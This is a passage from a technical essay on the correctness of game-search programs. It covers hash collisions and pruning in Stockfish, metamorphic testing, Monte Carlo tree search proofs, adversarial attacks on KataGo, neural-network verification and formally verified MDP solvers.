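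Many of these collisions do no harm, because the entry is too shallow or its bound doesn't end the search. The stored move may also be illegal in the new position. The documentation of rshogi-core, a library for a Japanese chess engine that uses the same scheme, describes the collision rate as low enough and the check for legal moves as a second safeguard.

Robert Hyatt and Anthony Cozzie, who both wrote championship programs, tested how many collisions an engine can tolerate and published the results in 2005. In the forum thread *Comparing results*, Hyatt reports that one collision in every 1,000 positions had no measurable effect. H.G. Muller replies that two bytes of the key would then be enough, since with groups of four entries they would produce one false match in about 16,000 lookups. Stockfish produces false matches less often than that.

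When a false match gives a move the wrong value, the error is usually "minimaxed away" within a few levels, as Kenneth Regan explains in *A Tricky Position For Chess Programs*. If the value is too low, the player usually has another move that is about as good. If it is too high, the position looks attractive to that player, so the opponent avoids it one level further up. The error can reach the root when a long line of forced moves leaves the players no alternatives.

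Regan knew of only one reproducible case in which a major program lost a high-level game because of a collision. This is presumably the case in his slides *Bug in Multiple Chess Programs*, where a collision made Shredder 9.0 lose a bishop and then a tournament game in 2005. He could reproduce the blunder only with a very small table of two megabytes.

Hyatt and Cozzie's result is about playing strength, and an engine can get a wrong search result without losing the game. The blog post *ulfdtybu transposition table key width* (2016) questions whether their conclusion still holds on faster computers and compares how Stockfish ranks Black's replies to the move e4 when it uses 16-bit and 32-bit keys. This comparison can show that collisions change the analysis, but not how often they make the engine lose.

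For a proof, the collision rate hardly matters, because a single false match makes a table entry invalid for the position that uses it. One could assume that no collision occurs during the search, but Stockfish with a full table would violate that assumption within a fraction of a second. Storing the complete position in every entry would solve the problem, but the entries would be much larger, so the table would hold fewer of them.

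### Moves skipped on purpose

Repetitions and collisions cause errors that programmers would avoid if doing so took no extra time or memory. Stockfish also deliberately skips moves that alpha-beta would search. It may miss the best move as a result, but the time saved lets it search other lines more deeply.

The best-known shortcut is null-move pruning. Before trying any real move, the program lets the player pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and searches the result less deeply than usual. With R as the reduction in depth, the main step is:

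```
v := −search(position after passing, −β, −β + 1, d − 1 − R)
if v ≥ β: return v
```

Null-move pruning assumes that moving is nearly always better than passing. If the player's score is still at or above beta after giving up a turn, some real move should be at least as good, and the program can stop without looking for it. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu explain in *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008) why the search uses a minimal window. The program only needs to know whether passing reaches beta, and searching with a minimal window determines this with the least work.

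The argument fails in zugzwang, where the player to move would rather pass. Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, Black has a king on e7, and White is to move. The position is a draw because the black king can answer every approach. If White could pass, Black would have to give way and White could promote the pawn. A null-move search that looks far enough ahead therefore reports a win for White in a drawn position.

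Programmers know about this case. According to Cafiero, in *The horizon problem*, most engines switch the shortcut off if the player to move is in check or has few pieces left. This handles the king-and-pawn example but not every zugzwang. To address this, David-Tabibi and Netanyahu confirm the result of the pass with an ordinary search of reduced depth. "Verified" in their title refers to this second search, not to formal proof, and the second search can also be wrong.

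Stockfish's glossary, *General terms*, describes several other shortcuts. A "quiet" move is roughly one that neither captures nor promotes a piece.

| Shortcut | What the engine does | When it can miss the best move |
|---|---|---|
| futility pruning | skips quiet moves when the evaluation is well below alpha | a quiet move prepares a strong threat |
| late move pruning | skips all quiet moves after the first few | the best move is quiet and low on the list |
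| late move reductions | searches moves less deeply if it expects them to be poor | the point of the move lies beyond the reduced depth |

For example, suppose a move gives up the queen but forces mate on the third ply. Plain minimax at depth 4 finds the mate. If the program ranks this move low and searches it only to depth 2, it finds the loss of the queen but not the mate, and rejects the move. The program would normally search the move again at full depth if the reduced search returned a value above alpha, but the lost queen keeps the value too low.

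So the equation between *search* and *negamax* is false for such an engine, even on an ideal computer with a perfect table. The witness criterion fails too, because a witness must contain every position down to the required depth. Stockfish has no required depth in that sense. Its glossary defines "depth" as a counter of successive searches, with "no simple connection to the actual depth searched in the game tree". Some lines are shorter than the counter, and the deepest are usually quite a bit longer.

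A different specification might require the engine to return the exact value of whatever tree its rules select. Proving this would establish little about chess, because the tree contains illegal passes and lacks many legal moves. The selection also depends on alpha, beta and earlier results, so the specification would have to repeat much of the program. Other properties are still worth proving, such as that the engine always returns a legal move and never reads outside its memory.

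Developers decide whether to keep a shortcut by playing games. A Stockfish change from July 2026, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819*, adjusts the depth reduction for null moves according to the evaluation. Another change, from August, had to show that it did not weaken the engine. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* gives the results:

| Time per game | Games | Won | Lost | Drawn |
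|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 41,504 | 10,764 | 10,559 | 20,181 |
| long | 111,234 | 28,827 | 28,702 | 53,705 |

The test compares the hypothesis that the change makes the engine 1.75 rating points weaker with the hypothesis that it makes the engine 0.25 points stronger. Developers accept the change once the results are about 19 times as likely under the second as under the first. A bug that lost one game in 10,000 would have far too small an effect for this test to detect. In the thread where Hyatt reported his collision result, a programmer says that even pruning rules that ought to be bad seem to do little damage, and that it is "sometimes astounding what kinds of errors the search can hide".

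### Threads, clocks and legal moves

Stockfish searches on several processor threads at once that share one transposition table. The Dafny proof comes close to allowing this, because it requires only that every entry be valid, whichever search produced it.

Each entry in the shared table has several fields, and a comment in an older copy of the Stockfish code notes that an update "is not atomic and can be racy". One thread can therefore read an entry while another is still writing it. The first thread may then combine the value from one search with the depth or label from another, and this mixture can be invalid even if both original entries were valid. Sharing the table also makes the result depend on the timing of the threads, so the same position can produce a different move on a second run.

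Time limits also interrupt searches. An engine usually searches to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, and when time runs out it plays the best move found so far. A theorem about a completed search does not apply to the interrupted one. It could still support a guarantee about the last completed depth, provided the interrupted search leaves no incorrect entries in the table. If the program has examined three of ten moves when it stops, the best value so far may be much too low, and storing it as an upper bound would then make the table invalid for the next search.

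The proofs also take the legal moves as given, while an engine has to generate them. Programmers test this part with a procedure called perft, which counts all the sequences of legal moves up to a certain length and compares the total with a known value. From the starting position of chess, the first five totals are:

| Plies | Sequences of legal moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 8,902 |
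| 4 | 197,281 |
| 5 | 4,865,609 |

A generator without en passant captures gets the first four totals right. At five plies it misses 258 captures and gives 4,865,351. The programmer can find the cause by comparing the totals for each first move, then for each reply, until only one position is left.

Perft is an effective test, and the Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Testing* calls it the standard one for new move generators. It can still miss an error in a situation that none of the test positions reaches, or two errors that cancel each other out. In *Metamorphic Testing of an Artificially Intelligent Chess Game* (2020), Liaqat, Sindhu and Siddiqui planted faults in an open-source engine and checked relations that should hold between its moves in related positions. This method exposed 71 per cent of the faults, including some that perft had missed.

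Perft also does not test rules that depend on the history of the game. Stockfish 18 fixed a rare bug involving repetition, en passant and pinned pieces, according to its release notes. The notes give no details, but the three could interact because two positions count as the same only if the same moves are possible in both. A pawn that seems able to capture en passant may be unable to do so because the capture would expose its king. A program that ignores the pin will treat that position as different from a later one with the same arrangement of pieces, and may miss a draw.

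### Testing an engine that plays better than its testers

Comparing an engine with plain minimax is no longer a useful test, since the engine's design allows the two to disagree. Human experts can't supply the right answers either, because the engine is much stronger than they are. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for right answers by comparing the engine's results for two related inputs. Manuel Méndez and colleagues applied this method to Stockfish in 2023, and four French researchers later repeated and extended the study. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, by Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, describes both studies.

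The simplest relation swaps the colours and turns the board round, so that each side takes over the other's position. The evaluation for the player to move should stay the same. Another relation reflects the board from left to right, which gives an equivalent position if castling is no longer possible. A third replaces a piece with a stronger one, which should not make that side's position worse.

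Méndez and colleagues did not require identical numbers. If the two evaluations from the same player's point of view are x and y, a pair fails the test only if it exceeds both of two limits:

```
|x − y| > ε     and     |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) > δ
```

The second limit allows larger differences when one side is winning easily. For a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 gave the player an advantage of 0.66 pawns, and 2.17 pawns after the colours were swapped. The difference is 151 hundredths of a pawn, which is about 0.53 of the sum of the two evaluations, 283. Both values exceed even the loosest limits in the study, 100 and 0.5, so the evaluations fail the test.

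Most tests ran at depth 10. Martin and colleagues obtained similar results with the original program and data. With the colours swapped, 30.93 per cent of positions failed under the strictest limits and 10.48 per cent under the loosest.

The original data included many random positions, chess problems and endgames, and depth 10 is shallow. Four strong players, two of them grandmasters, told Martin and colleagues that depth 10 was insufficient for any purpose. The researchers then varied the depth, the positions and the version of Stockfish. On the original data, a greater depth did not help, and the failure rate for swapped colours rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points. On realistic positions at depth 20, that rate fell sharply. For reflected boards, using 21,000 positions from games on Lichess, the average failure rate over all the limits was 3.4 per cent, and almost no pair differed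 by much more than 0.3 pawns.

They traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish generates moves. Reflecting the board changes this order. To test the explanation, they built two versions of Stockfish that listed corresponding moves in the same order, one for the original board and one for the transformed board. With the colours swapped, this removed the following share of the differences completely:

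| Positions | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| random | 95.4% | 10.0% |
| from Lichess | 64.45% | 4.94% |

Martin and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is "a feature, not a bug". They illustrate it with alpha-beta pruning, whose bounds depend on which move is searched first. This can't be the whole explanation, because the theorems in the earlier sections show that alpha-beta returns the same root value, the exact minimax value, for every order of moves. If the evaluation function treats the two boards alike, a verified fixed-depth search without a transposition table would pass this test with a difference of zero.

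The move order must therefore affect the search through the features that the proofs exclude. Under late move reductions, for instance, a move near the end of the list gets a shallower search than the same move near the front. If its advantage appears only at full depth, the program may find it on one board and miss it on the other. The order also determines which results are in the table when the program needs them.

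The study's evidence at depth 20 is also weaker than its conclusion suggests. Even if a remaining difference of less than 0.4 pawns counts as explained, the order of moves accounts for only about half of the differences. The larger differences remained unexplained in about 2 per cent of the random positions and 0.2 per cent of those from Lichess, although most seemed to involve a side that was already winning easily. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the failures always stopped beyond some depth, but each search ended after at most 15 minutes. The study gives good reason to reject the claim that Stockfish is full of faults, but it doesn't show that every difference is harmless, because without a specification nobody can say which differences the engine should produce.

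### Where bugs remain in verified software

If someone wrote a tournament engine with a verified search, its remaining bugs would probably be in parts the theorem does not cover. Two studies of verified programs in other fields support this.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs and compared the results of the code that compilers produced from them. They reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose main translation steps are proved in Coq to preserve the meaning of the program. The errors they found in CompCert were in parts without a proof. In one case, the model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number within an instruction. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong translations in the verified steps. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in the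 corresponding part.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. It reported 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. Most arose where verified code interacted with unverified code, for example when a system wrongly assumed how the network or disk would behave. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

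A verified engine would have similar boundaries. The search would rely on the table to return the right entry, on the other threads to finish writing it, and on the move generator to follow the rules. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated their tests on such boundaries, and a tool they built to do this could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Testing an engine this way would mean forcing hash collisions, reading half-written entries and stopping the clock mid-search, which ordinary test games do only by chance.

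## Go programs and the limits of a correct search

A search with none of Stockfish's shortcuts can still choose a losing move if its evaluation function is bad. The theorems about alpha-beta hold for every evaluation function, so they don't rule this out.

In the following tree, the evaluation function estimates the maximiser's chance of winning in per cent, and the brackets give the true result for the maximiser:

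```
root (max)
├── A (min)
│   ├── leaf 60 (win)
│   └── leaf 70 (win)
└── B (min)
    ├── leaf 80 (win)
    └── leaf 75 (loss)
```

Move A is worth 60 and move B is worth 75, so a verified search returns 75 and the program plays B. The minimiser then moves to the leaf estimated at 75 and wins. Only that leaf's estimate was wrong, and any estimate below 60 for it would have made the program play A.

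A specification could rule this out by requiring every evaluation to be correct. An endgame table meets that requirement, but nobody knows the true value of most positions in chess or Go.

### When deeper search chooses worse

Programmers usually search deeper to make up for a crude evaluation function, and *Research Re* (2024) cites several studies in which deeper search was associated with better play. In the early 1980s, however, Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied artificial games in which a deeper minimax search chooses worse moves. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) calls this game tree pathology.

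In a simple model, every position has two moves, and the values of the two resulting positions are independent. A position is lost for the player to move only if the opponent wins after both moves. If a fraction w of the positions at one level are wins for the player to move, the fraction one level up is 1 − w². With w ≈ 0.618, the fraction is the same at every level.

Now suppose the evaluation function labels each position a win or a loss and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, at every depth. A search of one ply then makes these errors:

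- If both moves lose (38.2 per cent of positions), the search must label both correctly, so it is wrong 19 per cent of the time.
- If exactly one move wins (47.2 per cent), the search is wrong if it misses that move and also labels the other correctly, which happens 9 per cent of the time.
- If both moves win (14.6 per cent), the search is wrong only if it misses both, which happens 1 per cent of the time.

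Overall, the search misjudges 11.7 per cent of positions, more than the evaluation function alone. The calculation can be repeated for deeper searches. The last column of the table is for a player who has one winning and one losing move, searches each to the given depth, and chooses at random if the labels are equal:

| Plies searched | Positions misjudged | Winning move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 90.0% |
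| 1 | 11.7% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 82.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 81.0% |

The search has no bug here. It returns the exact minimax value of the labels at every depth.

This pathology mostly does not occur in real games. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that three factors make pathology worse: many moves in each position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct values. In chess, one move usually changes little, so a player with a winning position often has several winning moves. In the model, the search is wrong in such positions only 1 per cent of the time. A chess evaluation also has hundreds of possible values rather than two.

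Abramson tested another explanation, that pathology arises in the artificial games because wins appear only at the bottom of the tree. A chess game can end in checkmate at almost any depth, and a search that reaches the mate gets an exact value. Abramson ran one program with two evaluation functions. The program showed pathology with the function that recognised wins only at the bottom level, but not with the one that recognised them at various levels.

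Nau and colleagues found that some parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah could still show pathology.

### Searching by sampling

The strongest Go programs don't use alpha-beta. Go has far more moves per position than chess, and counting material says little about who is winning. These programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its game tree one position at a time by repeating four steps:

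1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows promising moves until it leaves the stored tree.
2. Expansion: it adds the new position to the tree.
3. Simulation: it estimates the value of that position, originally by playing random moves to the end of the game.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the estimate to the average of every position along the path.

In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed UCT, the best-known rule for the first step. If a position has had N visits and move i has had n_i of them, the program chooses the move with the largest value of

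```
average_i + C · √(ln N / n_i)
```

The average is from the point of view of the player to move, and the constant C determines how much the program explores. For example, let C = 1 and N = 100. A move with an average of 0.60 after 80 visits scores 0.84, and a move with an average of 0.50 after 20 visits scores 0.98. The program tries the second move next because having fewer visits adds more to its score.

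The position's value is the average over all visits, here 0.58, while minimax would give 0.60. The two values converge only as the better move gets a growing share of the visits, so the equation between *search* and *negamax* is false for any ordinary finite search of this kind. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) analyses a different mean that can be closer to the maximum.

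AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, replaced the random games with a neural network. The network has two outputs: an estimate of who will win, and a probability P_i for each move. The selection rule becomes, in essence:

```
average_i + C · P_i · √N / (1 + n_i)
```

A move to which the network assigns a very low probability gets hardly any visits until the other moves have had a great many. The program learns by playing against itself. It trains the network to predict the winner of each game and the moves that the search selects, then uses the improved network for the next games. The evaluation function now consists of millions of numbers set by training rather than by hand.

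### What people have proved about it

Kocsis and Szepesvári argued that UCT converges, meaning that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root approaches zero as the number of simulations grows. This is plausible for a finite game, because the program eventually visits every line often enough to correct a bad initial estimate.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that this happens soon. Under UCT, the visits to a move that looks inferior grow only like the logarithm of N. If the best leaf lies behind two such moves in a row, its visits grow like the logarithm of a logarithm, and each further such move adds another logarithm. Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos analysed such cases in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), using trees in which one player makes all the choices. They measured regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best leaf. Even for a modified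 UCT with a better worst case than the original, the regret can grow as fast as exp(exp(D)), where D is the depth of the tree. For D = 4, this is about 5 × 10²³.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, say that the original convergence proof for the logarithmic bonus is also incomplete, because a position's average depends on choices deeper in the tree. These choices change during the search, so the results don't behave like repeated draws from a fixed distribution. They proved convergence for a variant whose bonus uses powers of the visit counts, and they observe that the programs descended from AlphaGo already used a similar form. Their proof assumes that each move has only one possible outcome. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) cites work from 2025 by Cömer and colleagues that extends the result to moves with random outcomes.

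Nobody repaired the gap in the proof for 13 years, even though the algorithm is one of the most widely used search algorithms. A proof assistant would have rejected the incomplete step, but nobody seems to have published a machine-checked convergence proof for any version of Monte Carlo tree search.

The closest work, *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) and *Reap* (2026), uses the algorithm to search for Lean proofs. *Reap* is itself written in Lean. When it finds a proof, it replays the steps from the beginning and has Lean check the result, so the search can contain errors without producing a false theorem. A Go program has no such safeguard, because no simple checker can confirm that a move in the middle of a game is good.

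### The attacks on KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest program with public code and networks, plays far better than any human when it uses a few thousand visits per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internal numbers.

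A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker exploited this rule by getting KataGo to pass too early, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The fault was easy to repair because the researchers could state exactly what KataGo must not do.

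The second attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The new networks stopped losing to the original attacker, but it won again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In the first, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds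 up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Network | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
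| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| after nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI. Each network from May 2023 onwards faced an attacker trained against it, so the rows for different networks measure different attacks.

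Tseng and colleagues found another weakness, the "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the move would repeat an earlier position. The network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal, but KataGo still lost 91 per cent of these games at 512 visits.

People can use the ring attack too. A Go expert on Wang's team learned it from the game records and beat KataGo without computer help, even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

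### Whether more search repaired the fault

More search reduced the weakness but did not remove it. In 2022, giving KataGo about 2,400 times as many visits cut the attacker's win rate from 97.3 to 72 per cent. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on powerful home computers. The results for one million and ten million visits come from only 50 games each, so a difference of five games could easily be chance.

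Some attacks fail against a deeper search. A newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of games against the network trained for nine rounds when that network used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. The network's final opponent from those rounds, which used another version of the ring attack, still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits.

The model of pathology gave each leaf an independent error, but KataGo's network tends to make the same error throughout the tree because the ring is on the board in nearly every position it evaluates. Averaging more of these estimates doesn't correct them. The search has to reach the capture, or a position close enough to it for the network to detect the danger. The convergence theorem covers this case in principle, since enough visits would expose the loss, but Wang and colleagues put the number of possible Go positions at about 10¹⁷².

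### Later defences and matches

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer networks in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They had the original attacker play 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. It won 70.44 per cent of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.91 per cent against the mixed one. Both networks were small and had learned from human games. They did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, so the result shows only that it resists an old attack better. Tseng and colleagues had already found that it is easy to defend against a fixed attacker, but that a new attacker then beats the defence.

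No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured a newly trained attack on a current KataGo network, but two reports from the summer of 2026 describe a relevant match. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with two extra stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the handicap at about 18 points and reports that KataGo could examine 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds per move. Neither report mentions a ring attack. Shin won the last two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points but said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with this handicap.

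In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool. He described chaotic moves that the program follows until it collapses, which resembles the earlier attacks. However, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reported his remarks, gives no game record or program version, so it is weak evidence that the fault persists.

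### What a verifier can prove about a network

Specialised tools can prove some properties of neural networks. The user specifies a range for each input and a condition on the output, and the tool tries to prove that the condition holds for every combination of inputs in those ranges. In image recognition, a typical property is that the answer stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1/255.

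Many tools calculate bounds layer by layer. Suppose a small network computes h = max(0, x − y) and then outputs 2h − 0.5, with x between 0.6 and 0.7 and y between 0.2 and 0.3. Then x − y lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so h does too, and the output lies between 0.1 and 0.5. This proves that the output is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. In larger networks the bounds are often too loose to prove the condition, so the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

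*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven such tools performed. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, since some properties of the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers had only about 70,000 parameters each because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. In the main part of the competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others.

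The tools can be wrong. Under the strict rules, three of them gave a total of 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which samples inputs and doesn't claim to prove its positive answers, gave 55 of these. The organisers also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another because of rounding. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but accepting a claim that a property holds depends on trusting the tool. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require a separately checkable proof for such claims.

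A property of this kind would not have protected KataGo. In image recognition, a tiny change to the picture should not change the answer, but in Go one stone can decide whether a large group lives. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a gap in it. A good evaluation function may have to treat these very differently. A useful specification would have to define which rings are safe, which generally depends on how the rest of the game goes with best play.

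## Verified solvers and checked answers in planning

Many planning problems have no opponent, but chance affects the outcome of each action. A robot's wheels may slip or a machine may break down, so the program looks for actions that work well on average. Researchers have proved the correctness of solvers for such problems, and of small programs that check the answers of unverified solvers.

### From an opponent to chance

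The usual model in planning is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a choice of actions in each. Action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) and leads to state t with probability p(t | s, a). Rewards are multiplied by a discount factor λ, where 0 ≤ λ < 1, for each step of delay. A policy chooses an action in each state, and the value of a state is the highest expected discounted total reward that any policy can achieve from it.

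These values satisfy the Bellman equation, shown here below the minimax equation for a position with the maximiser to move:

```
game:  value(s) = max over moves a of ( min over replies t of value(t) )
MDP:   value(s) = max over actions a of ( r(s, a) + λ · sum over t of p(t | s, a) · value(t) )
```

The Bellman equation for a Markov decision process (MDP) averages the values of possible next states, where minimax takes the minimum over the opponent's moves. A program can evaluate a finite game tree from the leaves upwards, but an MDP can return to an earlier state, so a state's value may depend on itself. The equation still has exactly one solution because the discount factor λ is less than 1.

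As an example, take a machine with two states and λ = 1/2:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | run | 4 | working or broken, each with probability 1/2 |
| working | service | 3 | working |
| broken | repair | 0 | working |
| broken | wait | 1 | broken |

The best policy is to run the machine when it works and repair it when it breaks, which gives the working state a value of 6.4 and the broken state a value of 3.2. If an opponent rather than chance determined the next state, every run would break the machine. Servicing it every time would then be better, with a value of 6.

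### Value iteration and when to stop

Value iteration finds the values by guessing them, putting the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeating this with the results. Starting from zero, it gives:

| Round | Working | Broken | Best action when broken | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | wait | 4 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 2 | repair | 1.25 |
| 3 | 5.813 | 2.625 | repair | 0.625 |
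| 4 | 6.109 | 2.906 | repair | 0.297 |
| 5 | 6.254 | 3.055 | repair | 0.148 |

The values approach 6.4 and 3.2 but never reach them, so the program needs a rule for stopping. To guarantee a policy within ε of the best, it can stop when the largest change is less than

```
ε · (1 − λ) / (2λ)
```

For ε = 0.5, this limit is 0.25, and the program stops after round 5.

The rule works because taking averages and maxima never increases the difference between two tables of values, and discounting multiplies it by λ. If the largest change in the last round was δ, the next change is at most λδ, the one after that at most λ²δ, and all future changes together are at most λδ/(1 − λ). In the example this bound is 0.148, and the actual errors are 0.146 and 0.145. The rule contains a 2 because the table may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one, each by up to this bound.

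Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, proved in Isabelle that value iteration with this rule returns a policy within ε of the best. They also verified three related methods. They defined a policy's value as an average over infinite random sequences of states and actions. They then proved that no policy with memory or random choices can beat the best policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

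Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's work exposed gaps in a standard textbook by Puterman. One gap concerned a variant of the algorithm that uses each new value immediately instead of waiting for the next round. Puterman assumed without proof that a single policy could be best in every state for such a round. They proved this, but had to change the algorithm's last step to guarantee the final policy.

### The cost of exact fractions

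Isabelle translates these solvers into Standard ML, so the trusted base includes the ML compiler, as well as an unverified parser that reads the problem files. The verified programs calculate with exact fractions, whose numerators and denominators keep growing. In the example, the value of the working state is 1601/256 after five rounds, and after 100 rounds the denominator would have 60 digits.

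Schäffeler and Abdulaziz tested the programs on 47 problems from a 2018 planning competition, with a limit of four hours and 4 GB of memory for each. Added up over all the problems, their results for value iteration and for the exact mode of Storm, an unverified solver, are:

| Program | Numbers | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, unverified | floating-point | 35 |
| Storm, unverified | exact | 29 |
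| verified algorithm | exact | 24 |
| verified algorithm, without the guarantee | floating-point | 41 |
| unverified program, then a verified last round | floating-point, then exact | 40 |

The last row combines speed with a guarantee. An unverified program does most of the computation in fast floating-point arithmetic, and the verified program starts from the resulting table. The theorem holds for any starting table, so a bad one cannot produce a wrong answer. It would fail the stopping test, and the verified program would have to continue.

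### Why rounding matters

Alpha-beta only compares and negates numbers, so an exact result is always the value of some leaf, possibly with its sign changed. No rounding is needed if the values are integers that stay within the machine's range. Value iteration multiplies and adds, and a standard floating-point number keeps only 53 binary digits, so rounding errors can accumulate. Even a tiny error can change the answer when the question is whether a probability is at most 1/2.

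The usual stopping test can cause a much larger error when there is no discount. Suppose a program uses value iteration to calculate the probability of reaching a goal. From the only undecided state, the next step leads to the goal with probability one in ten million, to failure with the same probability, and otherwise back to the same state. The true answer is 1/2. Value iteration starts at 0 and obtains 0.0000001 after one round. If the program stops when a round changes the value by less than 0.000001, it will stop there and report 0.0000001.

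Interval iteration avoids this error by calculating a lower bound that starts at 0 and an upper bound that starts at 1. In the example, the bounds would be imprecise but correct, still at about 0.43 and 0.57 after ten million rounds. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025), Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues verified this algorithm in Isabelle. Their proof extends to code in LLVM, a low-level language that a compiler turns into machine code.

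The program always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. If it kept three decimal places, it would store 1/3 as 0.333 and 0.334. The proof about real numbers then carries over without any estimate of the accumulated error. The method has to exclude negative numbers, because −2 is a lower bound for 1 but (−2) · (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 · 1.

Kohlen and colleagues proved that the bounds are correct and converge for real numbers, but for floating-point numbers they proved only correctness, which holds after any number of rounds. The floating-point proof therefore needs no stopping rule, and a program that stopped immediately with the bounds 0 and 1 would meet the specification.

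They put the verified code into mcsta, an existing solver, and compared it with two unverified versions on 49 problems with between one million and 100 million states. The verified version was about as fast as both, and the bounds always came within the required 0.000001 of each other.

The theorem assumes that the rest of mcsta prepares the problem correctly. Before interval iteration can converge, mcsta must merge groups of states in which a policy can stay forever. Kohlen and colleagues proved the mathematics of this step, but mcsta's code for it is unverified. The code that converts each probability from a fraction to floating-point numbers is also unverified. It converts the numerator and denominator, then divides twice, rounding down once and up once. Floating-point numbers cannot represent every integer above 2⁵³, so if converting a large numerator rounds it down, both results could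 be below the true probability.

### Checking answers instead of verifying solvers

A solver can also remain unverified, like Reid's, if a verified checker tests its certificates. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2024) combines the two approaches. Its algorithm handles MDPs whose states are combinations of variables, such as whether each computer in a ring is working or broken. A ring of 19 computers has 524,288 states, too many for a convenient table, so the algorithm approximates the values by a weighted sum of simple functions.

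Finding the weights is a linear programming problem, in which one optimises a sum subject to linear inequalities. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz left this to an unverified solver and verified the rest, including a checker for its answers. As a small example, suppose the task is to maximise x + y subject to two conditions:

```
 x + 2y ≤ 4
3x +  y ≤ 7
```

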